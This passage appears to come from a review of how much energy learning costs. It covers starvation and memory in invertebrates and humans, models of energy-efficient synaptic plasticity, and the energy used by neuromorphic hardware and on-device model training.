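Animals with much simpler brains provide more direct tests. Watrobska and colleagues (2026) cite a 2010 experiment by Kauffman and colleagues on the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. Young worms with the *eat-2* mutation, which makes them eat less, could not form long-term memory. This resembles the fly result, but the worms had been underfed since they hatched, and the mutation may affect memory in other ways. Feeding the worms shortly before training would be a useful test, since a meal at that point restored long-term memory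 in starved flies.

Starvation also changes the worms' synapses in ways that have little to do with saving energy. Ahmadi and Roy (2016), in *AMPK acts as a molecular trigger to coordinate glutamatergic signals*, found that AMPK, the energy sensor that also limits protein production in mouse neurons, alters glutamate receptors in two types of neuron in starved worms. The worms then stop searching nearby and travel farther. Mutants without the main form of AMPK kept searching locally and took longer to find food.

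In *Poor adult nutrition impairs learning and memory in a parasitoid wasp*, adult wasps given only water or sugar solution for 24 hours learned odours less well than wasps fed honey, and forgot them sooner. Those given only water did worst. Sugar solution provides energy, so the wasps given it may have lacked some other nutrient in honey. Training also affected how long the wasps lived, regardless of diet. If energy were the reason, one would expect training to do more harm to the wasps with the least energy.

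### Harm from learning in honeybees but not in bumblebees

Jaumann, Scudelari and Naug reported in 2013 that trained honeybees had less trehalose, the main sugar in insect blood, and died sooner. Jaumann and Naug had noted in an earlier conference abstract, *Learning kills*, that previous research had found no such harm in honeybees. The drop in blood sugar makes the 2013 study better evidence about energy than shorter survival alone would. But the bees could have either burned more sugar or released less from their reserves. A more recent honeybee experiment found no clear rise in carbon dioxide output after training.

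Amdam, Fennern and colleagues (2010), in *Honeybee Associative Learning Performance and Metabolic Stress Resilience Are Positively Associated*, found that bees that learned better also withstood metabolic stress better. This does not contradict the 2013 result, because healthy bees may be good at both even if learning slightly weakens each bee.

The most thorough test in bees measured effects on reproduction (Watrobska, Šima and colleagues, *Potential costs of learning have no detectable impact on reproductive success*, 2024). The researchers trained bumblebee queens that had just emerged from hibernation, when each must found a colony alone. For six days, 68 queens learned which of two colours came with sugar, and the rewarded colour switched every two days. Two control groups received the same amount of sugar without the learning task. Half of each group lived on 20% sugar solution and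 the other half on 40%.

The trained queens chose correctly in 84% of unrewarded tests, but they laid eggs as often and as early as the controls and produced as many offspring. They also ate no more than the controls. Of the queens on the richer sugar solution, 83% laid eggs, compared with only 49% of those on the weaker one, so the experiment could detect the effects of a serious energy shortage. Queens on the weaker solution drank more of it but still took in nearly 40% less sugar, and they learned as well as the others.

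However, even with a shortage that large, the experiment might not have detected the energy used by a memory. The highest estimate for a fly is about 100 mJ, and a queen weighs roughly 800 times as much, so the equivalent for her would be about 80 J. Even a queen on the weaker solution drank sugar containing about 3,700 J a day, so forming one such memory each day would take only about 2% of her intake. The result is good evidence that a bumblebee with constant access to sugar can get enough energy to learn, but it doesn't show that learning uses no extra energy. A wild queen also needs energy to fly, keep warm and fight infection.

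### Short fasts hardly affect people's test scores

*Acute effects of fasting on cognitive performance* (2025), a meta-analysis by Christoph Bamberg and David Moreau, combined 222 comparisons between fasting and fed people, with 3,484 participants. The average difference in cognitive performance was a negligible 0.02 standard deviations (95% credible interval −0.05 to 0.10). In *Does fasting dull your mental edge?* (2025), Moreau adds that children and adolescents did worse when they skipped meals, and that fasting adults did worse on tasks involving pictures or other reminders of food.

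This does not rule out an effect of hunger on people's memory. The median fast lasted 12 hours, roughly from dinner to breakfast, while Plaçais and Preat's flies went 21 hours without food before training, a large part of the time a fly can survive without it. Moreau notes that glycogen runs low only after about 12 hours, when the body begins to switch to ketone bodies. The effect of longer fasts is unclear, because the abstract of the meta-analysis reports slightly worse performance after them, whereas Moreau's article describes a smaller gap between fasting and fed people.

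Only about 30 of the 222 comparisons involved long-term memory, and most of the tests measured attention, self-control or other abilities. On a simple average of those 30 or so, fed people scored about 0.13 standard deviations higher, but the results vary widely in both directions. Psychologists also use "long-term memory" for recall after only minutes, which may not require new proteins. In a closer human equivalent of the fly experiment, people would learn something while fasting, continue the fast overnight, and take the test the next day.

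### How much of the fly result holds elsewhere

| Finding in flies | Evidence from other animals |
|---|---|
| Hunger prevents lasting memory | Underfed mutant nematodes do not form it; poorly fed wasps forget sooner |
| A signal stops it before fuel runs out | AMPK does this to late LTP in mouse brain slices |
| The brain saves energy when food is short | Male mice save it on visual signalling |
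| Forming a lasting memory shortens life | Trained honeybees die sooner, but bumblebee queens reproduce normally |
| Giving up lasting memory helps a starving animal survive | None |

The first two findings have support outside flies, but from different animals. Nobody has shown in the same mammal that hunger activates AMPK, that AMPK then blocks a lasting memory, and that the animal is better off as a result. *Metabolic regulation of synaptic plasticity in anorexia nervosa*, a 2026 review, proposes that AMPK and mTOR also link starvation to changes in synapses in people with anorexia. The proposal is plausible but relies heavily on connecting results from separate experiments.

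Padamsey and colleagues' underfed male mice would be good subjects for a direct test. Researchers could train them to avoid a place where they had received a shock, then test some after an hour and others after a day. If memory was weak only after a day, they could repeat the training with leptin or with an AMPK inhibitor in the hippocampus. If either treatment restored the memory while the diet stayed the same, that would mean a signal had blocked it. To find out whether blocking the memory helps the mice, researchers would also need to compare how much weight they lost with and without forming it.

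## Models of learning when changing a synapse costs energy

Experiments have not settled how much energy a lasting memory takes, but researchers can assume a figure in a model and work out the consequences, including how much of that energy an animal could save and when the rest is worth using. Models of plasticity seldom include energy, as Pache and van Rossum point out in *Energetically efficient learning in neuronal networks*. Van Rossum's group at the University of Nottingham, which also estimated how much energy a fly's memory takes, has built several that do.

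### Why a simple learning rule wastes energy

Li and van Rossum (2020), in *Energy efficient synaptic plasticity*, began with the perceptron, a single artificial neuron that learns to sort patterns into two classes. Each of its N synapses has a weight, a number that represents its strength. The neuron multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the results, and chooses a class according to whether the total is above a threshold. The weights change only when the answer is wrong, and each then moves by a small step η in the direction that shifts the total toward the correct side of the threshold. Training cycles through the P patterns until the neuron classifies all of them correctly.

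Nobody knows how much energy a real synapse uses when it changes, so Li and van Rossum assumed that the energy is proportional to the size of the change, whether the synapse gets stronger or weaker. The energy used for learning is then the summed size of all the weight changes:

M = Σᵢ Σₜ |wᵢ(t) − wᵢ(t − 1)|

Here wᵢ(t) is the weight of synapse i after step t, and M is in arbitrary units. If training takes T steps, the least energy that could have produced the same final weights is

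M_min = Σᵢ |wᵢ(T) − wᵢ(0)|,

which is what the neuron would use if each weight went directly from its first value to its last.

Actual learning takes much more than this, because correcting the answer to one pattern partly undoes the correction for another. Each weight goes up and down in something close to a random walk. After K updates it has travelled a total distance of Kη, but on average it is only about η√(2K/π) from where it started. The ratio of the two is √(πK/2). In simulations, Li and van Rossum found that K is about 2P/(2 − P/N)², which gives

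M / M_min ≈ √(πP) / (2 − P/N).

The denominator shrinks towards zero as P approaches 2N, the largest number of random patterns that a perceptron can learn. With 1,000 synapses and 1,000 patterns, learning uses about 56 times the minimum energy. With 1,900 patterns, each weight takes about 380,000 steps and ends up roughly 490 steps from its starting point, so the formula gives a ratio of about 770. Li and van Rossum give a ratio of about 900. Most of the difference arises because the steps are not quite independent, which made the variance of the final weights about 20% smaller than in a true random walk. Correcting for this raises the formula's ratio to about 860.

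The result does not depend much on how much energy a change is assumed to use. It was similar when only strengthening used energy, and when the energy was proportional to the size of the change raised to any power from 0 to about 2. Li and van Rossum also trained a larger network, with a layer of 100 neurons between its inputs and outputs, to recognise handwritten digits. It used at least 20 times the minimum energy at every level of accuracy.

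Most of this waste comes from storing many memories in the same synapses. Li and van Rossum cite evidence that neurons in the cerebellum and cortex work close to their maximum capacity, in which case the waste could be large. But a fly that learns about one odour needs few corrections, so a random walk can't explain why flies eat more or die sooner after spaced training.

### Saving up changes before making them permanent

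Since most of the energy goes into changes that later ones cancel, a neuron could save energy by letting changes cancel before making any permanent. Li and van Rossum proposed a way to do this, called synaptic caching. Each synapse's strength is the sum of a transient weight s, which fades, and a permanent weight l. Every change first goes into s. When the absolute value of s at any synapse exceeds a threshold θ, the neuron consolidates all of its synapses by adding each s to the corresponding l and resetting s to zero.

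Changing l uses energy in proportion to the size of the change, as before. Maintaining a transient weight uses less energy, c per unit of weight at each step. In this scheme, ARM and early LTP are the transient changes, and LTM and late LTP are the permanent ones.

The best threshold is a compromise. If θ is low, the neuron consolidates often and makes permanent many changes that it will soon reverse. If θ is high, it has to maintain large transient weights for a long time. When transient weights do not fade, the total energy is approximately

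N[η²K/θ + θ(1 + cT)/3].

The first term is the energy for consolidation. A random walk takes about (θ/η)² updates to reach the threshold, so K updates lead to about Kη²/θ² consolidations, each of size θ. The second term is the energy for maintaining the transient weights, which average θ/3, plus one last consolidation at the end. The total is smallest when

θ = η√(3K/(1 + cT)).

For example, suppose a neuron learns 1,000 patterns on 1,000 synapses and c is 0.001. The best threshold is about 14 update steps, and learning uses about 8 times the minimum energy instead of 56 times. The saving disappears when c reaches about 0.05, because maintaining the transient weights then uses as much energy as caching saves. If transient weights neither fade nor use energy, the neuron should consolidate only once, at the end of training, which uses only the minimum energy.

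If transient weights do fade, the neuron loses some of what it has learned before consolidating it, and has to learn it again. When maintenance uses little energy, a high threshold is still best, even though learning is slower. When maintenance uses a lot, frequent consolidation is better, and the neuron can even learn faster than one whose weights never fade. In the network that recognised digits, energy use with caching ranged from close to the minimum to as much as without caching, depending on how fast the weights faded and how much energy maintenance used.

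Caching resembles synaptic tagging and capture, an effect in the mammalian brain. Weak stimulation of a synapse normally produces only a temporary change and leaves a molecular tag. Strong stimulation elsewhere on the neuron triggers the production of new proteins, which go to all of the tagged synapses, so the weakly stimulated synapse keeps its change too. In Li and van Rossum's model, the neuron likewise consolidates all of its synapses when one passes the threshold. But caching saved about as much energy when each synapse consolidated alone, so saving energy does not explain why real synapses share proteins.

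The model fits the fly experiments less well. Li and van Rossum predict that enough transient change should trigger consolidation by itself. But massed training includes as many shocks as spaced training and does not produce LTM, so the rest intervals must contribute something other than accumulated change. Caching also makes the transient change itself permanent, whereas ARM and LTM seem to exclude each other in flies, and late LTP in mammals is not simply a continuation of early LTP. Neurons may still save energy by delaying permanent changes, but they would need a record of what to change other than the transient changes themselves.

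Li and van Rossum also left out the energy that a synapse needs after it has changed permanently. *Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity categorizes and improves energy efficiency* (2026) includes this in a simulated network of spiking neurons, as ongoing energy use that rises with the total strength of the synapses. It estimates that the two sides of the synapses make up about 89% of a neuron's membrane, which suggests that maintaining them could take a lot of energy. Li and van Rossum note that including such ongoing energy use would make delaying consolidation even more worthwhile.

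### Changing fewer synapses

A neuron can also save energy by leaving most of its synapses unchanged. Back-propagation, the standard way to train an artificial neural network, instead works out how each weight contributed to an error and then adjusts all of them. *Competitive plasticity to reduce the energetic costs of learning* (Van Rossum and Pache, 2024) measured how much energy back-propagation uses as a network grows. The networks had 784 inputs, one for each pixel in an image of a handwritten digit, a hidden layer of 100 to 10,000 neurons, and ten outputs. Training stopped when a network recognised 95% of the digits in a separate test set.

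They measured energy in two ways. M₁ is the summed size of all synaptic changes, as in the perceptron. M₀ is the number of changes regardless of size, which would be the better measure if starting a change takes more energy than making it larger. M₀ grew roughly as N_h^0.75 and M₁ as N_h^0.43, where N_h is the number of hidden neurons. To learn the same task, a network with 10,000 hidden neurons therefore made about 32 times as many changes as one with 100, and used about 7 times as much energy by the M₁ measure. The larger network learned in fewer steps, but not few enough to make up for its extra synapses.

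Van Rossum and Pache then restricted which synapses could change.

| Synapses that can change | Number of changes (M₀) | Summed size of changes (M₁) |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | Grows steeply with network size | Grows less steeply |
| A new random set for each image | No saving | No saving |
| A fixed random set | Large saving, but still grows in large networks | Large saving, but still grows in large networks |
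| A fixed subnetwork running from input to output | Does not grow with network size | Does not grow with network size |
| Those with the largest proposed changes for each image | Large saving | Little saving |

A fixed random set is less efficient than a subnetwork because a hidden neuron may have input synapses that can change but output synapses that cannot, or the reverse, which makes some of the changes of little use. In a subnetwork, a neuron's input and output synapses are either all able to change or all fixed. The best size for the subnetwork was about 60 hidden neurons by the M₀ measure and 100 by M₁, however large the rest of the network was.

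The competitive plasticity of the title means changing only the synapses with the largest proposed changes. Only about 1% of the synapses changed for each image, but the selection kept shifting, so most synapses changed at some point. When van Rossum and Pache trained a small network until it stopped improving, keeping most of the synapses fixed lowered its final accuracy, while competition hardly affected it. Combining competition with a subnetwork saved the most energy in networks without caching.

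Van Rossum and Pache estimate that if a macaque changed every synapse in its primary visual cortex to learn a task like this one, it would make about 100,000 times as many changes as necessary and use about 700 times as much energy by the M₁ measure. This is a very long extrapolation, since the region has about 300 billion synapses, nearly 40,000 times as many as the largest network they trained. The estimate is better evidence that brains can't learn by changing every synapse than of how much energy they save by changing fewer.

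Restricting plasticity also has a limit, because storing many memories in a small subnetwork would bring its neurons closer to capacity, where the perceptron wastes the most energy. The most efficient number of plastic synapses must therefore depend on how much the animal needs to remember. In flies, each smell activates only a few mushroom body neurons, so learning already changes only a small share of synapses.

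A network can also save energy by learning from fewer examples. *Lazy learning* (2023) describes a rule that skips uninformative examples and reduces energy use, as measured by M₁. In its pure form, the rule learned from only a few examples near the boundary between two classes, and the network then did worse on new examples. A version with an added memory component avoided most of this problem and was almost as efficient.

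### The energy that a reliable synapse needs

A real synapse responds differently each time a signal arrives, but the measures described so far represent its weight as an exact number. *Energy budgets govern synaptic precision and its regulation during plasticity* (Malkin, O'Donnell and Houghton, 2026) proposes that the energy available to a synapse limits how consistent its responses can be.

Suppose a synapse has n sites, each of which releases one packet of transmitter with probability p, and each packet produces a response of size q. The mean response is then μ = npq, and its variance is σ² = np(1 − p)q². Malkin and colleagues measure precision as μ²/σ², which equals np/(1 − p). A synapse can therefore become more reliable by adding sites or by raising the probability of release at each one.

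Both take energy. More sites mean more machinery to maintain. Better odds require more calcium in the sending cell, which it must then pump out. Malkin and colleagues write the energy budget as

E = 0.95 [p/(1 − p)]^(1/4) + 0.05n,

in arbitrary units. The power of 1/4 is there because the odds of release rise with about the fourth power of the calcium concentration. If the synapse divides its budget so as to make its responses as consistent as possible, n rises in proportion to E, and the odds rise in proportion to E⁴. Precision is the product of the two, so it rises with E⁵. For the same mean response, doubling the budget makes the synapse 32 times as precise, and an extra 10% makes it about 60% more precise.

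Malkin and colleagues tested this on 95 sets of recordings from five published experiments, which measured synaptic responses in the visual cortex and hippocampus before and after the synapses strengthened. They calculated each synapse's initial budget from the mean and variance of its responses before strengthening. They then predicted its new budget from how much it had strengthened, and its new variance from that budget. For synapses not used to fit the model, these predictions were better than ones that assumed the budget had not changed or the variance had grown in proportion to the mean. Most budgets increased.

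If this is right, a strengthened synapse uses more energy every time it carries a signal. Learning would then require ongoing energy that neither M₀ nor M₁ includes. An animal short of food would have to consider the energy needed to keep and use a memory as well as to form it.

But none of these experiments measured energy. The budget before strengthening is the fifth root of μ²/σ² multiplied by a constant, so a larger budget is another way of describing a more reliable synapse. The results are good evidence that synapses become more reliable in a predictable way when they strengthen, but much weaker evidence that energy sets the limit. In two of the five experiments, the strengthening faded within six minutes, so those two provide little evidence about lasting memory.

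A better test would be to reduce a synapse's energy supply and measure its responses. Padamsey and colleagues' underfed mice provide a partial test. Their vision became less precise, as one would expect from the model. However, the model predicts that a synapse with a smaller energy budget will release fewer packets and, if its mean strength stays the same, respond more strongly to each. In the mice, each receptor channel let less current through. This doesn't refute the model, because the mean currents also fell, but the mice seem to have saved energy in a way the model does not describe.

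### When a fly should pay for a lasting memory

An animal that is short of food has to balance forming a memory against keeping its energy reserves, however efficiently its brain learns. Öner and Denktaş (2025), in *Metaboplasticity*, simulated neurons in which a low metabolic rate directly suppresses synaptic strengthening, but such a model cannot show whether this suppression benefits the animal. To address this, Jiang and colleagues calculated how long simulated flies would live with each kind of memory.

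Each fly has a reserve M, from 0 when it is empty to 1 when it is full, which corresponds to about 1 joule. The starvation hazard, the probability of starving to death on a given day, is

h_M = exp(−cM).

The constant c, which is unrelated to the c in synaptic caching, controls how quickly the danger grows as the reserve falls. Jiang and colleagues set it to 3.9 so that a fly with a full reserve lives for about 50 days.

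With this formula, forming a memory of the same size is much more dangerous for a hungry fly. Suppose that it takes 0.1 of a full reserve. A fly that starts at 0.8 raises its daily risk of starving from about 4% to 7%, while one that starts at 0.3 raises it from 31% to 46%. Suppose also that a smell leads to something that kills one in ten of the flies that approach it. An untrained fly approaches half the time, so the smell adds about 5 percentage points to its daily risk of dying. If the memory removes that risk, it lowers the first fly's total risk, because it adds only about 2 points of starvation risk, but it raises the second fly's, because it adds about 15.

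The hazard also determines how much the future matters. Being able to avoid a danger next week is of little use to a fly that will probably starve before then. Models of learning by reward usually need a separate assumption to make distant outcomes count for less, but here this discounting follows from the chance of dying.

If a fly approaches the smell, the outcome R is −h_s, where h_s is the probability that approaching will kill it. If it stays away, R is 0. The fly keeps a running average of past outcomes, R̄, and the synapses behind its choice change in proportion to R − R̄, the difference between the actual and expected outcome. That change is stored as either ARM or LTM. ARM uses no energy but shrinks to 34% of its strength each day. LTM does not fade, but forming it uses some of the fly's energy reserve.

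Jiang and colleagues modeled this energy use in two ways. In one, each unit of weight change uses 0.27 of a full reserve, so small corrections use little. In the other, every change uses 0.1, whatever its size. They first gave 10,000 flies a reserve of 0.5 and a smell with h_s = 0.2. The flies did not eat and used energy only to form LTM.

| Memory the flies used | Average lifetime |
|---|---|
| ARM only | 5.6 days |
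| LTM only, energy proportional to the change | 4.4 days |
| LTM only, same energy for every change | 2.4 days |

Flies with ARM never avoided the smell more than 70% of the time, because they partly forgot it from one day to the next. Flies with LTM almost always avoided it after about four days but had less energy left. For these half-full flies, the better memory did not make up for the energy it used.

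Jiang and colleagues then let each fly switch between the two. It formed LTM whenever

c_M·M + c_R·ΔR > 1,

and otherwise used ARM. ΔR is the prediction error, the size of the difference between R and R̄. The constants c_M and c_R set how much weight the fly gives to its reserve and to its surprise. When the energy was proportional to the change, flies lived longest with c_M at about 1.01 and c_R at about 1.76. Jiang and colleagues plot the lifetimes as curves and give no single figure, but flies that switched outlived those that used only ARM or only LTM across the range of dangers tested, up to h_s = 0.2. The same two constants worked almost as well as constants tuned to each level of danger.

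Rearranging the rule shows how surprised a fly must be before it forms LTM. ΔR has to exceed (1 − 1.01M)/1.76.

| Reserve, M | Daily risk of starving | Prediction error needed for LTM |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 31% | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 0.28 |
| 0.8 | 4% | 0.11 |

In this model the prediction error cannot exceed h_s, so a fly with a reserve of 0.3 would form LTM only of something that kills at least 40% of the flies that approach it, twice the greatest danger in the simulations used to tune the rule. Even at h_s = 0.2, a fly needs a reserve above 0.64 to form LTM the first time it meets the danger. If it approaches again the next day, it already expects most of the harm, so the error is only about a third as large and the reserve must be above 0.87. Under this rule, flies use energy to form LTM after the first large error and store smaller corrections as ARM.

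The exact form of the rule matters less than the information it uses. Flies did just as well when forming LTM required both the reserve and the error to pass separate thresholds, and when it required at least one of them to. The straight-line rule also cannot be right when the reserve is almost empty. At M = 0, a fly following it would still form LTM if the error were above 0.57, although in the model such a fly has no chance of surviving the day.

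Whether LTM helped simulated flies survive depended on their food income as well as their reserves. When Jiang and colleagues added a fixed daily loss of energy to their model, flies that formed LTM died sooner, since they were going to starve anyway. With a daily gain, flies with LTM outlived those with ARM. An animal that can expect a meal should therefore form a lasting memory more readily than an equally thin one that cannot. This may help explain why hungry flies that form a protein-dependent memory of a shock have usually eaten close to the time of training.

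In an appendix, Jiang and colleagues find more generally that ARM is the better choice when the danger is mild, when further learning would hardly change the fly's behaviour, when ARM fades slowly, and when LTM uses a lot of energy. A short life expectancy also favours ARM, because the fly has less time to benefit from a lasting memory.

### How far the conclusions depend on the assumptions

The most uncertain assumption is how much energy each synaptic change takes. The results of both sets of simulations depend strongly on whether this energy varies with the size of the change. Simulated flies that always used LTM lived little more than half as long when every change took the same energy as when the energy was proportional to the size of the change. In van Rossum and Pache's networks, changing only the synapses with the largest updates saved a lot of energy by the M₀ measure but little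 by M₁. One could test whether larger changes take more energy by giving real flies the same number of spaced training cycles with weaker or stronger shocks and measuring their heat output. If stronger memories took more energy, that would favour M₁.

The total may be wrong too, because Jiang and colleagues estimated it from lost survival time, which may partly reflect thirst. If the true figure were close to the far lower estimates from the chemistry of synapses, the simulated flies would gain almost nothing by giving up LTM. There would then have to be another reason why real flies stop forming LTM when they starve.

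Karbowski's low estimate would not change Li and van Rossum's ratios, which compare one way of learning with another, but 900 times a tiny amount of energy may still be small. The estimate describes synapses as they are now, after any energy savings that have evolved, so it doesn't show that the brain could also supply enough energy for a less efficient way of learning.

All of these models also assume that the energy is used at the synapses and that the total is the sum of what each synapse uses. If training instead puts the brain or body into a state that uses more energy regardless of how many synapses change, restricting plasticity would save very little. Van Rossum and Pache acknowledge that replay, for example, might use a large amount of energy that does not depend on the number of synapses.

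Jiang and colleagues assume that ARM uses no energy, which is probably wrong because neurons burn fatty acids to form it. Their main result would still hold if ARM used too little energy to shorten a fly's life noticeably. However, a fly would have to replace about two-thirds of its ARM each day to keep it at a constant strength. If each unit of ARM took a tenth as much energy as a unit of LTM, renewing it for about 15 days would use as much energy as forming LTM once. This would hardly affect the simulated flies that used only ARM, which lived for less than six days on average, but it could matter for an animal with years to live.

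The prediction error also poorly predicts when real flies form LTM. In the model, the error is largest, and LTM most likely, the first time a fly encounters the danger. Fed flies normally need at least five spaced training cycles, and by then the shock should no longer be surprising. Jiang and colleagues chose to study only the effect of energy reserves and not the training schedule, so their rule may describe whether a fly has enough energy to form LTM but not what normally triggers it.

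The model fails most clearly on food memories. In another set of simulations, approaching a smell added half of a full energy reserve, and starvation was the only danger. A short-lived memory was best when the smell came every day, since each visit refreshed it, but LTM was better when the smell came every second day. LTM extended life most in flies with large reserves, whereas real flies form LTM of sugar only if they are hungry.

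Changing the model's parameters is unlikely to fix this. If the risk of starving climbs more and more steeply as reserves fall, spending a given amount of energy always adds less risk for a full fly than for a hungry one. Hunger would favour LTM only if a food memory were worth enough more to a hungry fly to outweigh the extra risk. The model could achieve this by making the reward depend on need, so that sugar produced a large prediction error in a hungry fly and almost none in a full one.

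Researchers could test this by activating neurons that signal hunger in well-fed flies and then training the flies with sugar. The flies would have full reserves but would behave as though they needed food. If they formed LTM, the hunger signal would be enough to permit it, and a model based only on reserves would omit the variable that matters most for this kind of memory.

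## What learning costs a machine and who pays for it

Besides using synaptic caching to explain real synapses, Li and van Rossum suggested that it could save energy in neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate neurons and synapses. It would help there only if changing a weight takes energy. In *Constrained Hebbian Learning Supports Efficient Representational Allocation under Structural Constraints*, Inoue, Röhrbein and Knoblauch (2026) point out that an ordinary computer's processor carries out every calculation however weak the connection is, so even a useless weight takes energy. But they also write that the metabolic cost of maintaining synapses is irrelevant on such machines, because processors have no "energy expenditures analogous to neural tissue". This comes close to suggesting that ordinary computers can change weights without using energy.

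Calling a machine's learning "free" could mean that it uses no energy, that it uses far less than an animal's learning, or that it uses energy the machine does not need to keep running. Every machine uses energy to learn. Whether machines use far less than a fly depends on what one counts, and the usual comparison makes machines look more efficient than they are. Learning usually does not take energy a machine needs to keep running, although some devices learn on a small reserve that can run out.

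### The energy needed to change one weight

Some neuromorphic chips store a weight as a physical property of a component, such as how well it conducts electricity, rather than as a number in memory, as an ordinary computer does. In *Forward-only learning in memristor arrays with month-scale stability*, Renaudineau, Diallo and colleagues (2026) trained arrays of up to 8,064 memristors, components whose conductance depends on the voltages they have received before. Each contains a thin conducting filament, and a short pulse of less than one volt dissolves a little of it. Because the pulses mainly lower conductance, each weight is the difference between the conductances of two memristors, so a pulse to one lowers the weight and a pulse to the other raises it. The arrays learned to tell four species of bear apart with about 90% accuracy, with software doing much of the calculation.

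Each pulse used 35 picojoules (pJ), and the group estimates that newer components would need 0.84 pJ. The conventional method, which repeats and checks pulses until the conductance reaches a target, uses 387 pJ per change.

Energy estimates for other designs vary widely. *Personalized Spiking Neural Networks with Ferroelectric Synapses for EEG Signal Processing* (2026) estimates 13.8 nanojoules (nJ) per weight change in components that store the weight as electrical polarisation, but cites about 3 pJ for much smaller ones. *A Memristive Synapse for Online STDP Learning and Inference in SNNs* (2026) gives 64 pJ for a simulated circuit. For comparison, *SpikeBill* (2026), a tool for estimating the running costs of neuromorphic chips, estimates that passing one signal through a synapse takes about 23 pJ.

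| Event | Energy | Basis | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memristor, single pulse | 35 pJ | Measured | Renaudineau and colleagues |
| Memristor, newer components | 0.84 pJ | Estimated | Renaudineau and colleagues |
| Ferroelectric synapse, one change | 13.8 nJ | Estimated from device measurements | *Personalized Spiking Neural Networks with Ferroelectric Synapses for EEG Signal Processing* |
| Memristive synapse circuit, one change | 64 pJ | Simulated | *A Memristive Synapse for Online STDP Learning and Inference in SNNs* |
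| One signal through a synapse, no change in weight | 23 pJ | Estimated | *SpikeBill* |

These figures do not suggest that hardware uses much less energy than a living synapse. Based on Karbowski's typical figures for the rat, an hour of plasticity uses about 1 to 3 pJ per synapse, similar to one or a few pulses in the best memristors. Training took up to about 1,000 pulses per memristor, or roughly 35 nJ at the measured energy per pulse.

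The energy per weight change also leaves out what a circuit uses just by being on. The simulated memristive synapse draws a constant 138 microwatts, about 20 times as much as a whole fruit fly. In half a microsecond, it uses as much energy as changing the weight once.

Reading the weights takes energy too. In Renaudineau and colleagues' experiment, the pulses for a full training run used 251 microjoules, but reading the memristors with slow laboratory equipment would have used 21 millijoules, over 80 times as much. They expect a purpose-built chip to narrow the gap to about a factor of two. By contrast, *Modeling Memristor-Based Neural Networks with Manhattan Update* (2025) found that changing the weights took 90 to 95% of the energy in simulated training. The energy per weight change is therefore a poor guide to the total unless one knows how the rest of the chip works.

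### Why a fly and a solid-state drive are hard to compare

Girard and colleagues compared their estimate for the fly, 10 mJ per bit, with a typical solid-state drive. The drive writes up to 3 gigabytes a second and draws about 10 watts, so it uses roughly 0.5 nJ per bit. On these figures, the fly uses 20 million times as much energy per bit.

However, the drive figure is for writing billions of bits at full speed, while the fly stores perhaps ten. Girard and colleagues acknowledge that computers are optimised for large chunks of data. If the drive ran at 10 watts for a hundredth of a second to store ten bits, it would use 10 mJ per bit, the same as the estimate for the fly.

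A fly also has to work out what to store, while the drive receives bits that another machine has already worked out. A fairer comparison would include the energy that machine used. Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann (2026), in *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone*, measured this kind of energy use on an iPhone 17 Pro by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights that tailors a language model to one user, on 405 of a person's product reviews. Training used 26.2 kilojoules, nearly half of a full battery charge.

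The adapter takes up a few megabytes. If it is 3 megabytes, training used about 1 mJ per bit, only ten times less than the estimate for the fly. This comparison is also rough, because many of the adapter's bits may carry little useful information, and counting only the useful ones would raise the phone's energy per bit. Writing the finished adapter to a solid-state drive would take about 12 mJ in total, around two million times less than training it.

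The fly's figure may also be far too high. Girard and colleagues' estimate from synaptic chemistry, 9 nJ for 1,000 synapses, is only 0.9 nJ per bit, about twice the drive's figure. So the evidence that machines store a bit with far less energy than a fly depends on the estimate from the behaviour of whole flies. It does not show that machines need far less energy to learn.

### Moving data between memory and processor

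The phone used most of its energy running the language model rather than changing the adapter. Each training step sent an example through the model's 3 billion fixed weights and then corrections back through them. The adapter's calculations and updates took only about 7% of the time.

A processor usually keeps most of its weights in separate memory chips and has to fetch them before using them. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that fetching 64 bits from a separate chip takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules (pJ), compared with a few pJ for a calculation. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) puts the ratio of fetching energy to calculation energy at 325 to 650. These figures come from an older generation of chips, but the same paper also reports about 1,300 pJ for a recent type of memory. Memory designed for fast AI processors uses less energy.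 *RPU* (2026) cites 3.44 pJ per bit for one type, or about 220 pJ for 64 bits, which is still many times the energy of a calculation.

Fetching a bit once takes 20 to 40 pJ, less than writing it to a solid-state drive. But training fetches the same weights repeatedly and may save the result only once. After about 12 to 25 fetches, moving a bit has used more energy than saving it. *New Tools, Programming Models, and System Support for Processing-in-Memory Architectures* (2025) cites research in which moving data between processor and memory took more than 62% of a mobile device's energy during common tasks.

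Li and van Rossum point out that a synapse avoids this problem, because its temporary and permanent changes happen in the same place. Memristor arrays partly avoid it too, since the components that store the weights can also do the multiplication.

Chirimuuta (2026), in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, argues that digital computers use so much energy for a more general reason. Engineers design them to run any program, so their parts have to behave as simple switches, and most of the physical properties of those parts go unused. The brain, by contrast, signals using the chemistry that its cells already have. Chirimuuta gives the example of signalling with a forearm. A digital code uses only two positions, up and down, while an analogue code could also use every angle in between but would be easier to misread.

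If this is right, the most efficient learning hardware will depend closely on the material it is made of, as memristors do. Chirimuuta goes further, arguing that matching the brain's abilities will probably require living tissue or a major breakthrough in other materials. Changing a memristor takes little energy, which is some evidence that inorganic parts can work well in their own way. But this doesn't refute the argument, because a memristor's single conductance captures very little of what happens in a synapse.

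### Whose energy it is

These figures don't measure whether learning leaves the machine itself worse off. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* cites a projection by the International Energy Agency that data centres' electricity use will rise from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to about 950 in 2030. That electricity comes from the grid, and the companies that run the data centres pay for it.

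A fly draws on the same reserves to form a memory, move around, repair its body and produce eggs, so energy used for a memory is unavailable for the others. A server does not grow or repair itself, so an extra day of training increases its operator's electricity bill but takes no energy away from upkeep. The operator might stop training because electricity has become too expensive, which would be a form of energy gating, but it would protect the operator's money.

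A starved fly dies and its memories are lost, but a server that loses power keeps the contents of its drives, and someone can turn it on again. Memristors also hold their weights well. Renaudineau and colleagues tested 3,456 of them and found that about 91% had drifted only slightly after 90 days.

Learning can still damage a machine, because repeated changes wear out some kinds of memory. Renaudineau and colleagues applied 1.5 million pulses to each of four memristors, and all four still worked. That is enough pulses to train an array more than 1,500 times, so the wear is slow. But more electricity cannot reverse it, whereas a fly can eat to replace the energy it used.

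### Phones that learn on battery power

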